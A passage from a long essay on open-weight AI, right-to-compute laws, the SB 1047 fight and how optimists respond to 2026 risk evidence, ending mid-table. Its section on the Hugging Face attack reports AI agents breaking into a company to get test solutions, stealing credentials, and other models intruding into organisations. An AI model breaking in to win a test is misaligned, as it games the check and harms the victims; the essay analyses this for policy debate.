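Licences may also have mattered less than their defenders believe. O'Reilly Radar's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* notes that programmers collaborated successfully on Unix even though AT&T licensed it on proprietary terms. It argues that Unix's design helped, because it was made of small parts that outsiders could improve separately.

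These criticisms bear on whether openness is sacred to its advocates. Those who value it as a way to free particular people should want to know whether open weights do that, and should support a different policy if they don't. An advocate who wants every model released but has never asked whom that would free is treating openness as an end in itself.

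## Freedom to compute and to build as a sacred value

Advocates of open weights defend the freedom to publish models, while right-to-compute campaigners defend the broader freedom to own computers, run programs and build things with them, whether or not anyone shares the results. Tetlock and his co-workers listed the libertarian commitment to individual autonomy among their examples of sacred values, and the right to compute comes close to applying that commitment to computers. Its supporters usually present it as an old right applied to a new tool. The idea owes a lot to a dispute about encryption.

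### Code as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him he needed a licence under the munitions rules of the time. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

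The export rules for encryption were easy to ridicule. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it but not a disk containing the same programs, even though anyone abroad could type in the code from the book.

Bernstein's lawyers argued that programmers explain ideas to each other in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations. If that is right, a licence rule makes people ask the government's permission before they speak, which American courts almost never allow. A district judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco also ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority said it was not treating all software as expression, and the dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer.

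The victory has less legal force than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Other appeals courts took a middle position. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the court held that the Constitution protects source code but the government may still regulate what code does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order that kept a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

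AI companies have begun to use the argument too. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, partly on free-speech grounds, to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. According to the National Law Review, a judge later that month approved an agreement to pause enforcement, and Colorado enacted a narrower replacement in May. That left the free-speech question open.

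EFF worked for Bernstein, but it also supports some government limits on computing. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) wrote on the group's behalf that California's new limits on automated decisions about workers were "vital protections".

### "Outlawing mathematics"

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it amounts to outlawing mathematics. The complaint had some merit in disputes about encryption. In 2017 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, said that the laws of mathematics were commendable but only Australian law applied in Australia. Cryptographers mocked him because they know of no reliable way to build a cipher that police can break but criminals can't, even if the law requires one.

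Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI model is a list of numbers, and running it is multiplication and addition.
2. Governments should not outlaw mathematics.
3. So governments should not restrict AI models.

The first premise is more or less true, but any computer file can be written as a number. In 2001 Phil Carmody found a prime number that, written in binary, is a compressed copy of a program for unlocking DVDs. His discovery made the ban on the program look silly. But a hospital's stolen patient records can also be written as a number, and a law against publishing them does not outlaw arithmetic.

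The second premise is attractive because nobody should go to prison for proving a theorem. But most proposed AI rules concern what people do with machines, such as training a very large model or selling access to it, and these rules no more outlaw mathematics than a limit on buying explosives outlaws chemistry.

The size of the computation matters too. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many, so a rule with that threshold doesn't affect ordinary personal computing. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each a thousand times faster than the laptop, would need about four months.

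The slogan has a better argument behind it. The number of operations used in training is a crude measure of what a model can do, and as training methods improve, smaller runs produce equally capable models. Legislators might therefore keep lowering the limit until it applied to ordinary researchers. Someone with this worry can still support a well-drafted rule, but someone who rejects all regulation of AI because it is "mathematics" would do so whatever the evidence of harm.

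The claim that a computer extends human thought has a similar weakness, since a car extends walking and drivers still need licences. The claim is most convincing when people use a machine in private, such as to keep a diary or work through an embarrassing problem. New Hampshire's bill, as reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), bases the right on privacy as well as on property and free expression. A company that rents out a data centre to millions of customers is much less plausibly protecting its own thoughts.

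### The test in Montana's act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to government rules, permits and tests that restrict people in privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. The definition of those resources covers nearly everything from sensors to quantum computers. A restriction has to meet three conditions:

- It must serve a compelling interest, meaning one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means.
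- It must be demonstrably necessary, so officials presumably need evidence and not just a plausible fear.
- It must be narrowly tailored, so it can't reach much further than the harm it addresses.

The legislators gave four examples of compelling interests, without ruling out others: risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres.

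Suppose the fans of a data centre produce 70 decibels at the nearest bedrooms every night. The county asks the operator to reduce the noise and he refuses, so it sets a night-time limit of 50 decibels. This restriction would almost certainly pass, because nuisance is on the list, the county can use its measurements and the operator's refusal to show that the rule is necessary, and the operator can still run all his computers if he builds a sound barrier.

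Now suppose the county requires a permit for any household that owns more than four graphics processors, because people can use them to make deepfakes, which are also on the list. The permit would fail on both necessity and tailoring, because most people with that much hardware use it for something else, anyone can make a deepfake with one processor or an online service, and prosecutors can charge people who distribute deepfakes.

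It would be much harder to judge a rule that required independent tests before a company published the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest. But the company would argue that the state could not demonstrate that the tests were necessary, because no such model had caused a pandemic, and the state would reply that it could not wait for that evidence. The outcome would depend on how a judge read the word "demonstrably".

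A numerical example shows how this differs from both ordinary weighing and a flat refusal. Suppose a restriction takes 10 units of benefit from computer users and, if the danger is real, prevents 100 units of harm.

| Chance that the danger is real | Ordinary weighing | Montana's test | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No restriction (prevents 5 on average, costs 10) | No restriction | No restriction |
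| 20% | Restriction (prevents 20, costs 10) | Probably no restriction | No restriction |
| 95% | Restriction (prevents 95, costs 10) | Restriction | No restriction |

Judges don't calculate like this, but the right has its effect roughly in the middle row. The state gives up some worthwhile restrictions in exchange for protection against bad ones. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade group, calls the same standard in New Hampshire's bill "strict scrutiny", the name of the toughest test that American courts apply to laws limiting basic rights. The law professor Adam Winkler found that about 30% of the laws that faced strict scrutiny in federal decisions from 1990 to 2003 survived it. So the act still makes a trade-off, though one that heavily favours the computer's owner.

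The act puts only one duty on operators. A company that lets a critical AI system control infrastructure must write a risk-management policy, but it may do so after deploying the system, and the act sets no deadline or penalty. Many accounts describe a stricter law. The Mackinac Center says the act includes a mechanism for returning systems to human control and an annual risk review, and quotes it as limiting the government to interests "in public health or safety". An earlier print from the Montana Legislature contains that phrase, but the enacted text has none of these three provisions, and the legislators struck "shutdown capabilities" from the title. The changes spared operators a duty and let officials appeal to interests other than health and safety.

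The act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass an AI law and exempt it from the act. In practice, the act mostly restrains agencies, counties and cities. *Right to compute* (2025) appears in the Montana Code Annotated in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property.

### The other bills and the campaign

None of the bills in the three states that followed Montana had become law by summer 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* protects owning, using, developing and deploying AI systems, and it explicitly exempts the legislature. It requires narrow tailoring but omits the phrase "demonstrably necessary". FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, but shows no vote by the full House.

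In New Hampshire, a House committee backed a right-to-compute bill 15–0 and the House passed it in March, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Senate sent it for further study in May, ending its chances for the year. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) closely follows Montana's text and has made no visible progress since a House committee received it.

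The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers nearly the same text in its *Right to Compute Act*. The model bill has the same test and the same four examples but leaves out the duty on operators. ALEC featured it in a policy toolkit published in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

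The only proposal with absolute wording was a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire. According to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026), it said that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", and legislators killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. The quoted phrase comes from the Second Amendment. American courts uphold many restrictions on guns, so even this wording might not have produced an absolute right.

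Campaigners use stronger language than the bills. The Mackinac Center calls access to computing "not a privilege to be granted by the government" but an extension of rights people already have. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urges government to pursue illegal conduct and leave "the technological tool itself" alone. If followed, this principle would rule out testing a dangerous model before anyone had misused it, whereas the legal test leaves open whether such testing is allowed.

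Yet the same campaigners openly name exceptions. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, quoted by the Mackinac Center, told readers in Ohio that the bill was "not a 'hands-off' approach" and that fraud would stay illegal. NetChoice mentioned fraud and deepfakes in its testimony. Campaigners trying to persuade a committee have reasons to sound moderate, but if they held computing sacred, they would probably be less comfortable listing grounds for restricting it.

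### The fight over SB 1047

The biggest American dispute about the freedom to build AI came in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by size and ignored how risky their uses were.

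Opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several well-known researchers. The table lists their main claims and how each held up.

| Claim | What was in dispute |
|---|---|
| Founders could go to jail | Early versions made developers certify some statements under penalty of perjury, which applies to deliberate lies and not to honest mistakes. The Brookings Institution called the jail claim a misrepresentation. Amendments in August removed the perjury provision. |
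| Startups could not afford to comply | The $100 million threshold exempted almost all of them. They might still have suffered if large companies had released fewer models for them to build on. |
| Companies would leave California | The bill applied to developers doing business in the state, wherever they had their offices. The veto left the prediction untested. |
| The bill would end open weights | Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But a developer who published weights could still have faced a lawsuit over what others did with them. |

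The claim about open weights was the strongest, because a developer who can't cut off users faces more risk from such a lawsuit. The jail claim spread widely even though it was the weakest.

Some opponents attacked the supporters as well as the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed "delusional think-tanks" for the idea of existential risk that motivated the bill. Others called supporters doomers. The news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, who led one of the bill's sponsoring groups, had co-founded a company that might profit from safety testing. He then gave up his stake. Nancy Pelosi more mildly called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, so they could not fairly be dismissed as outsiders. Supporters often accused the companies of putting profit before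 safety.

Most of the opponents' public arguments against SB 1047 were about its consequences, and some opponents responded to changes in the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July and concluded in August that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. In 2025 California passed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it met much less resistance. Many companies had apparently objected more to the size of SB 1047's burden than to being regulated at all.

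### Political money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. It backs candidates of both parties who favour light, national rules for AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a safety law for frontier models and was running for Congress. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

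Financial self-interest is enough to explain why companies spend this much. Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million, and a $50 million campaign lowers the chance of its passing from 50% to 35%. The campaign saves the company $75 million on average, so it is worth the money even if nobody there cares about freedom.

Self-interest is worse at predicting which side a person takes. SB 1047 would have covered Anthropic and xAI, but Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version and Musk endorsed it. A careful company might want its rivals forced to be careful, but if that counts as self-interest, then self-interest fits both sides equally well, as with the July 2026 letter. It also doesn't explain why volunteers and libertarian legislators with no shares in AI companies care about the right to compute.

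Reactions to a federal proposal offer a better way to separate commercial motives from a belief in the freedom to compute. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would stop states from requiring tests before companies release models. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major technology firms, praised it and asked Congress to set a national standard. A company that dislikes complying with fifty sets of rules has good reason to want one federal rule, but someone who believes that computing is a fundamental right should want to limit federal restrictions at least as much as state ones.

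Money probably matters most through its effect on which beliefs get heard. A think tank scholar may have believed in the right to compute for decades, and a donor who needs that argument this year can pay to have it repeated in every state capital. The scholar is still sincere, and the donor's money doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

### Why not reweigh a right?

Defenders of the right to compute can say that rights are useful because officials are not allowed to reconsider them whenever they are alarmed. If a freedom were reviewed every year, and each review had a 5% chance of ending it in a moment of panic, it would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting 20 years. People would hesitate to build a business or a dissident newspaper on such a freedom. It would also be least secure for unpopular people, who need it most.

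Governments have often overstated dangers. In 1971 the Nixon administration told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely harm national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat from the publication. Officials also warned that strong encryption would protect criminals and terrorists. It does protect some of them, along with nearly every online payment. Export restrictions on encryption also made websites less secure. Software makers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers to comply with the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted them. The researchers could break one in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

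This argument defends Montana's test well but the slogan about mathematics poorly. Free speech has limits too, such as those on threats and fraud, and judges set them by weighing harms in advance and then holding to the result. The examples are also selective, since governments were slow to act on asbestos and tobacco, and a history of those failures would support caution.

The bigger difficulty is that Montana's legislators wrote one standard for all computing, from a spreadsheet to a model that might help design a weapon. Society can usually survive a mistake about a spreadsheet and has time to correct it. The four dangers the legislators listed were all familiar at the time. They could add a fifth, for models that independent testers find to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, and define in advance what test result would count as a demonstration. This would give officials no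 new room to overreact to ordinary software, and developers would know where the limit was.

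## How optimists respond to evidence of risk

Under Montana's test, officials must show that a restriction on computing is necessary, and the companies behind the July 2026 letter asked for rules that respond to demonstrated harm. Those demands are reasonable if the people making them would recognise sufficient evidence. The events of 2026 provided plenty of evidence about powerful AI, some of it reassuring, so one can compare how much optimists changed their views with how much the evidence should have changed them.

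### Low estimates and fixed ones

Suppose Priya builds apps on open-weight models and thinks there is a 5% chance that such models will cause serious harm within five years. Researchers run a test that would give an alarming result 60% of the time if the harm is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't. The result is alarming. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, harm is coming in 50, and the test gives an alarming result in 30 of those and in 95 of the other 950. So harm is coming in 30 of the 125 cases with an alarming result, and Priya should raise her estimate to 24%.

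A reassuring result should have lowered her estimate to about 2%. She can't count such a result in favour of open weights and then dismiss an alarming one from the same test.

If Priya agrees that the alarm was six times more likely if harm was coming, but keeps her estimate at 5%, the evidence has not changed her belief. Few people do this openly. More often they dispute the factor of six. Priya might think that these researchers would raise the alarm half the time even if open weights were harmless, in which case her estimate should rise only to about 6%. That is a reasonable answer if she can explain what is wrong with the test and would accept a better one. It starts to look like an excuse if she finds the same fault in every alarming test and never in a reassuring one.

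A change in belief is also hard to see when someone starts with a very low estimate. Someone who began at 0.1% should move only to about 0.6% after the same alarm. And Priya may think that restrictions make sense only above 30%, so she could move from 5% to 24% without changing her public position. A second, independent alarm of the same strength would take her to about 65%, and she would then have to change her policy or explain why not. An unchanged position after one piece of evidence is therefore only a weak sign that someone hasn't updated, but it becomes a stronger sign as the evidence accumulates.

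### What the tests found

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published a useful measurement of open-weight risk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with earlier closed models. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

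The testers also used simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full run on the networks, compared with about $85 for the closed model.

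The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI regards the results from them as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. The results also do not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

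Optimists can cite a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. The two institutes examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly by asking it to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a gap of a few months can be wide when the leading models are improving quickly.

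People can also agree on the size of the gap between open and closed models but disagree about whether a small gap is good. The Cato Institute cites a January 2026 study that put open models at more than 90% of the capability of closed ones, and treats this as good news for people who need cheap and flexible tools. For AISI, a short gap means that defenders have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards on downloadable models, so the developer's precautions don't make up for the lost preparation time.

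The best evidence about biology is more reassuring. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory procedures of the kind needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the series, so the models gave no significant help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual procedures, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

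An optimist can fairly cite this trial against anyone who claimed that the chatbots of 2025 were turning amateurs into virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it can't show how much the stronger models of 2026 would help.

AISI, whose job is to look for danger, also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a model is safe enough to publish. That isn't evidence that any particular model is dangerous, but it means outsiders usually have to take the developer's word that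 a model passed its tests.

### Compared with what?

Advocates of openness often answer alarming findings by asking what the danger would be without the model. A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads adds little to a world with libraries. The extra danger that a release adds is its marginal risk, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure. Someone who claims that open models make a certain misuse worse should go through six steps:

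1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm, in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write fraudulent emails, for example, but criminals were already writing them, and email filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. Showing only that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off.

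Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each of seven threats, and found that six left out or only partly completed some of these steps. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. They then assessed two threats themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. The marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people seemed considerable to them. People had adapted open image models to depict particular victims, which was harder for non-experts to do with older tools, and several cases had already been documented.

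People from Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, all organisations with a stake in openness, co-wrote the paper. They found that open models had done clear harm, and they called for a crackdown on the distribution of models made for this purpose. People who held openness sacred would have struggled to write that. But the images were already circulating, and it is easier to accept evidence of harm that has happened than a forecast of harm.

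Their low estimate for cyberattacks has held up less well. It explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. After the jumps that AISI measured in 2026, anyone who still cites the estimate needs to redo step six, though the answer may be the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still described as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

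Developers have adopted this way of thinking. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers gave extra weight to "differential harm", the change in dangerous capability relative to existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained versions of gpt-oss to be as harmful as they could make them, then compared these with three Chinese open-weight models and with closed ones. OpenAI decided that the release would not be substantially more dangerous than what people could already get.

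### A baseline that moves

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel fault that decision because a comparison with existing models is "a moving target". Once gpt-oss was released, it became one of the existing models that the next developer could compare a new model with.

Suppose existing tools create a 1% chance of some disaster each year, and every developer refuses to publish a model that raises this chance by more than a tenth over the tools already available. If twenty models then come out one after another and each raises the chance by 9%, all twenty comply with the rule, but the yearly chance rises to 5.6%.

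Several groups of researchers have objected to measuring a new model's risk against that of models already released. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), shifting baselines can allow a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing an open release with the previous one as a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes clearer labels as a first step, since company policies often don't make clear whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with one that contains the riskiest models already released.

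Judging a model's risk relative to models already available can also affect a company's own precautions. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this marginal risk approach generally sensible, but reports that some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* compares marginal-risk reasoning to a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, whose staff feel less guilty because other laboratories are careless too. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would condemn that laboratory, because it is a separate source of pandemics and adds very nearly the full 1%. A second hacking model adds much less risk if criminals already have one just as good. The standard goes wrong when people assume that a new model merely replaces an old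 one and don't check whether it adds a danger of its own.

The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A developer can't recall a rival's model, so the developer can reasonably ask what one more release would change. A legislature can make a rule for all developers at once, so it should compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world without it. An optimist who uses the developer's baseline to argue against a general law is making the wrong comparison.

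The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed in November 2026, still compares open models with existing tools but does not treat that comparison as decisive. It calls for new evaluations when circumstances change after release, and for the most extensive testing for any open model more capable than the best closed ones.

Asking for evidence of marginal risk is reasonable if a study could provide it. For example, an advocate of open weights might ask researchers to show that novices using a new model do at least twice as well at a dangerous task as novices using the best model already available. A trial could test this before release, because the baseline and the required result are both specified. But if the advocate asks for proof that open weights have already caused a catastrophe, no test could provide it, because the only acceptable evidence is the event the tests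 are meant to prevent.

The American government runs a voluntary safety review for AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Optimists who say that evidence of risk is missing ought to want these models included, because testing them could provide that evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

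In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The agents had entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

OpenAI later explained that its models had been taking a test of hacking ability, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them. Uren (2026) adds in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards to see how capable the models were, and that one of the models was not yet on the market.

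Hugging Face's investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. When the safeguards on closed models blocked the work, they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also meant they did not have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, to another company.

The episode strongly supported the case for open weights, and advocates cited it. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* concludes from the episode that the risks don't depend on whether a model is open or closed. Cato cited it too, though it wrongly named Anthropic's Claude as the attacker. The error doesn't affect the argument, since both companies' leading models are closed.

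But the attack is also evidence that AI agents can break into a technology company without a human directing them. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people will soon be able to download something with similar abilities. Uren expects this, and he predicts that someone will strip the safeguards from later models and misuse them. In the same article, he opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because GLM-5.2 was so useful to Hugging Face.

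Hugging Face, whose business depends on openness, wrote in its disclosure that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own staff had to work around one. It added that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised keeping a capable model ready on one's own machines. The Atlantic Council also declined to conclude that the technology is harmless.

Cato conceded less. It argues that restrictions are the greater danger "right now", which leaves room for a different answer later, but it doesn't say in the article what would change its view.

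The other intrusions of the summer also involved closed models. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Advocates of open weights can truthfully say that the best-known AI break-ins of 2026 came from companies that keep their best models closed.

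That record depends partly on who monitors the models. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one. The two companies compared notes because OpenAI's security staff had noticed the activity on their own systems. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on private machines, no developer would have had any activity to notice.

If investigators could trace one in 20 attacks that use downloaded models, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that they had traced none of the first ten. So the absence of a proven case is weak evidence that open weights are safe, and a demand for one is hard to meet for reasons unrelated to how much harm there is. Some of the benefits also go unseen, because companies that use open models to fight off intruders rarely publish the details.

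### September's call for a slowdown

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that AI systems were helping to improve themselves. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Several of the industry's best-known figures responded within days. Most of them have jobs that favor optimism about AI, even if they don't hold it as a philosophy.

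| Person | Response | What they thought would justify holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and accepted outside evaluators | Unfinished safety work before a major training run |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backed outside evaluators and "deliberate pacing" | The need to keep AI under human control |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejected a slowdown and new rules | Doubt about whether a product is safe to launch |
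| David Sacks, former White House adviser on AI | Questioned the companies' motives | Unreleased models that are genuinely dangerous, in which case their makers should slow down |
| Jack Dorsey, Block | Backed independent evaluation and opposed limits set by the leading companies | Not stated |

Altman changed his position the most. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, but *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company later wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Altman attributed the change to the attack by his own agents, which he called a wake-up call. He also set a limit, saying, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." By then, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had paused some training for about two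 weeks, so it had already given something up for its new position.

Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he had already signed a call for a pause in 2023 and endorsed SB 1047, so he had changed his mind about Anthropic, which he used to criticise, not about AI risk. Nadella's case is harder to interpret. Microsoft had signed the July letter supporting open weights, which acknowledged that these carry real risks, and in September he still wanted open and closed models to thrive side by side. His support for evaluators is consistent with what Microsoft had already said.

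Huang did not change his position. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that he also told companies to hold back products until they were certain of their safety, but did not ask the government to step in. This rule is sensible and, taken literally, strict, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An answer to the evidence of 2026 would have to cover what companies do before a launch.

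Sacks argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI believe their unreleased models are dangerous, they can simply agree not to build them, and they shouldn't ask for special regulatory treatment in return, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. This is a fair test of the companies' sincerity but less fair as a policy, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei had asked for antitrust exemptions for this reason, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for them.

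Dorsey's objection was about who would decide. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). People can hold that view however large they think the risk is. The same article lists Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, among the sceptics, but he was answering a question about demand for chips when he said nothing had changed "in the least".

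The reported responses didn't include probabilities, so they don't show how far anyone's estimate of the risk moved. The speakers' opinions also match their interests. Huang sells the chips that faster development requires, and a slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead, as the investor Michael Burry complained. Altman's change is the hardest to explain by interest alone, since OpenAI had to admit that its own agents were the problem. But a company in that position may need to look careful to keep its customers.

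The Manhattan Institute says open-weight models must pass independent evaluations before they are published, a clearer condition than any the executives offered. It also admits that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish may be narrow.

### Doubting that a ban would work

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, gave a different reason for not slowing down. He told an interviewer that "the genie's out of the bottle", because dangerous models already exist and some can be downloaded. He did not deny the risk, which his company makes money from, but he doubted that slowing down would help.

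Many opponents of restrictions on open weights argue that the restrictions would be hard to enforce, and this argument has solid support. *Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and Meyers, 2026), a November analysis for the legal site Lawfare, asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council had already pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have to cover awkward cases, such as an American company that already runs one on its own servers, an American startup that has improved one, or a modified version on a server in Europe. Just Security argues that restricting the spread of models is unlikely to succeed while developers on every continent are sharing and adapting them. Kapoor and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image models, many of which run on an ordinary laptop.

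Others stress the downsides of a ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and warns of retaliation. Some people who aren't optimists also have doubts about a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by a writer who worries about AI catastrophe, reports that most safety organisations have stayed neutral on it.

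A person can therefore update on the evidence and still oppose a ban. Suppose that serious harm from open weights would be a loss of 100 units, and that a ban would lose 10 units of benefits. The table shows how much harm a ban would prevent on average.

| Chance of serious harm | Ban prevents a tenth of it | Ban prevents half | Ban prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
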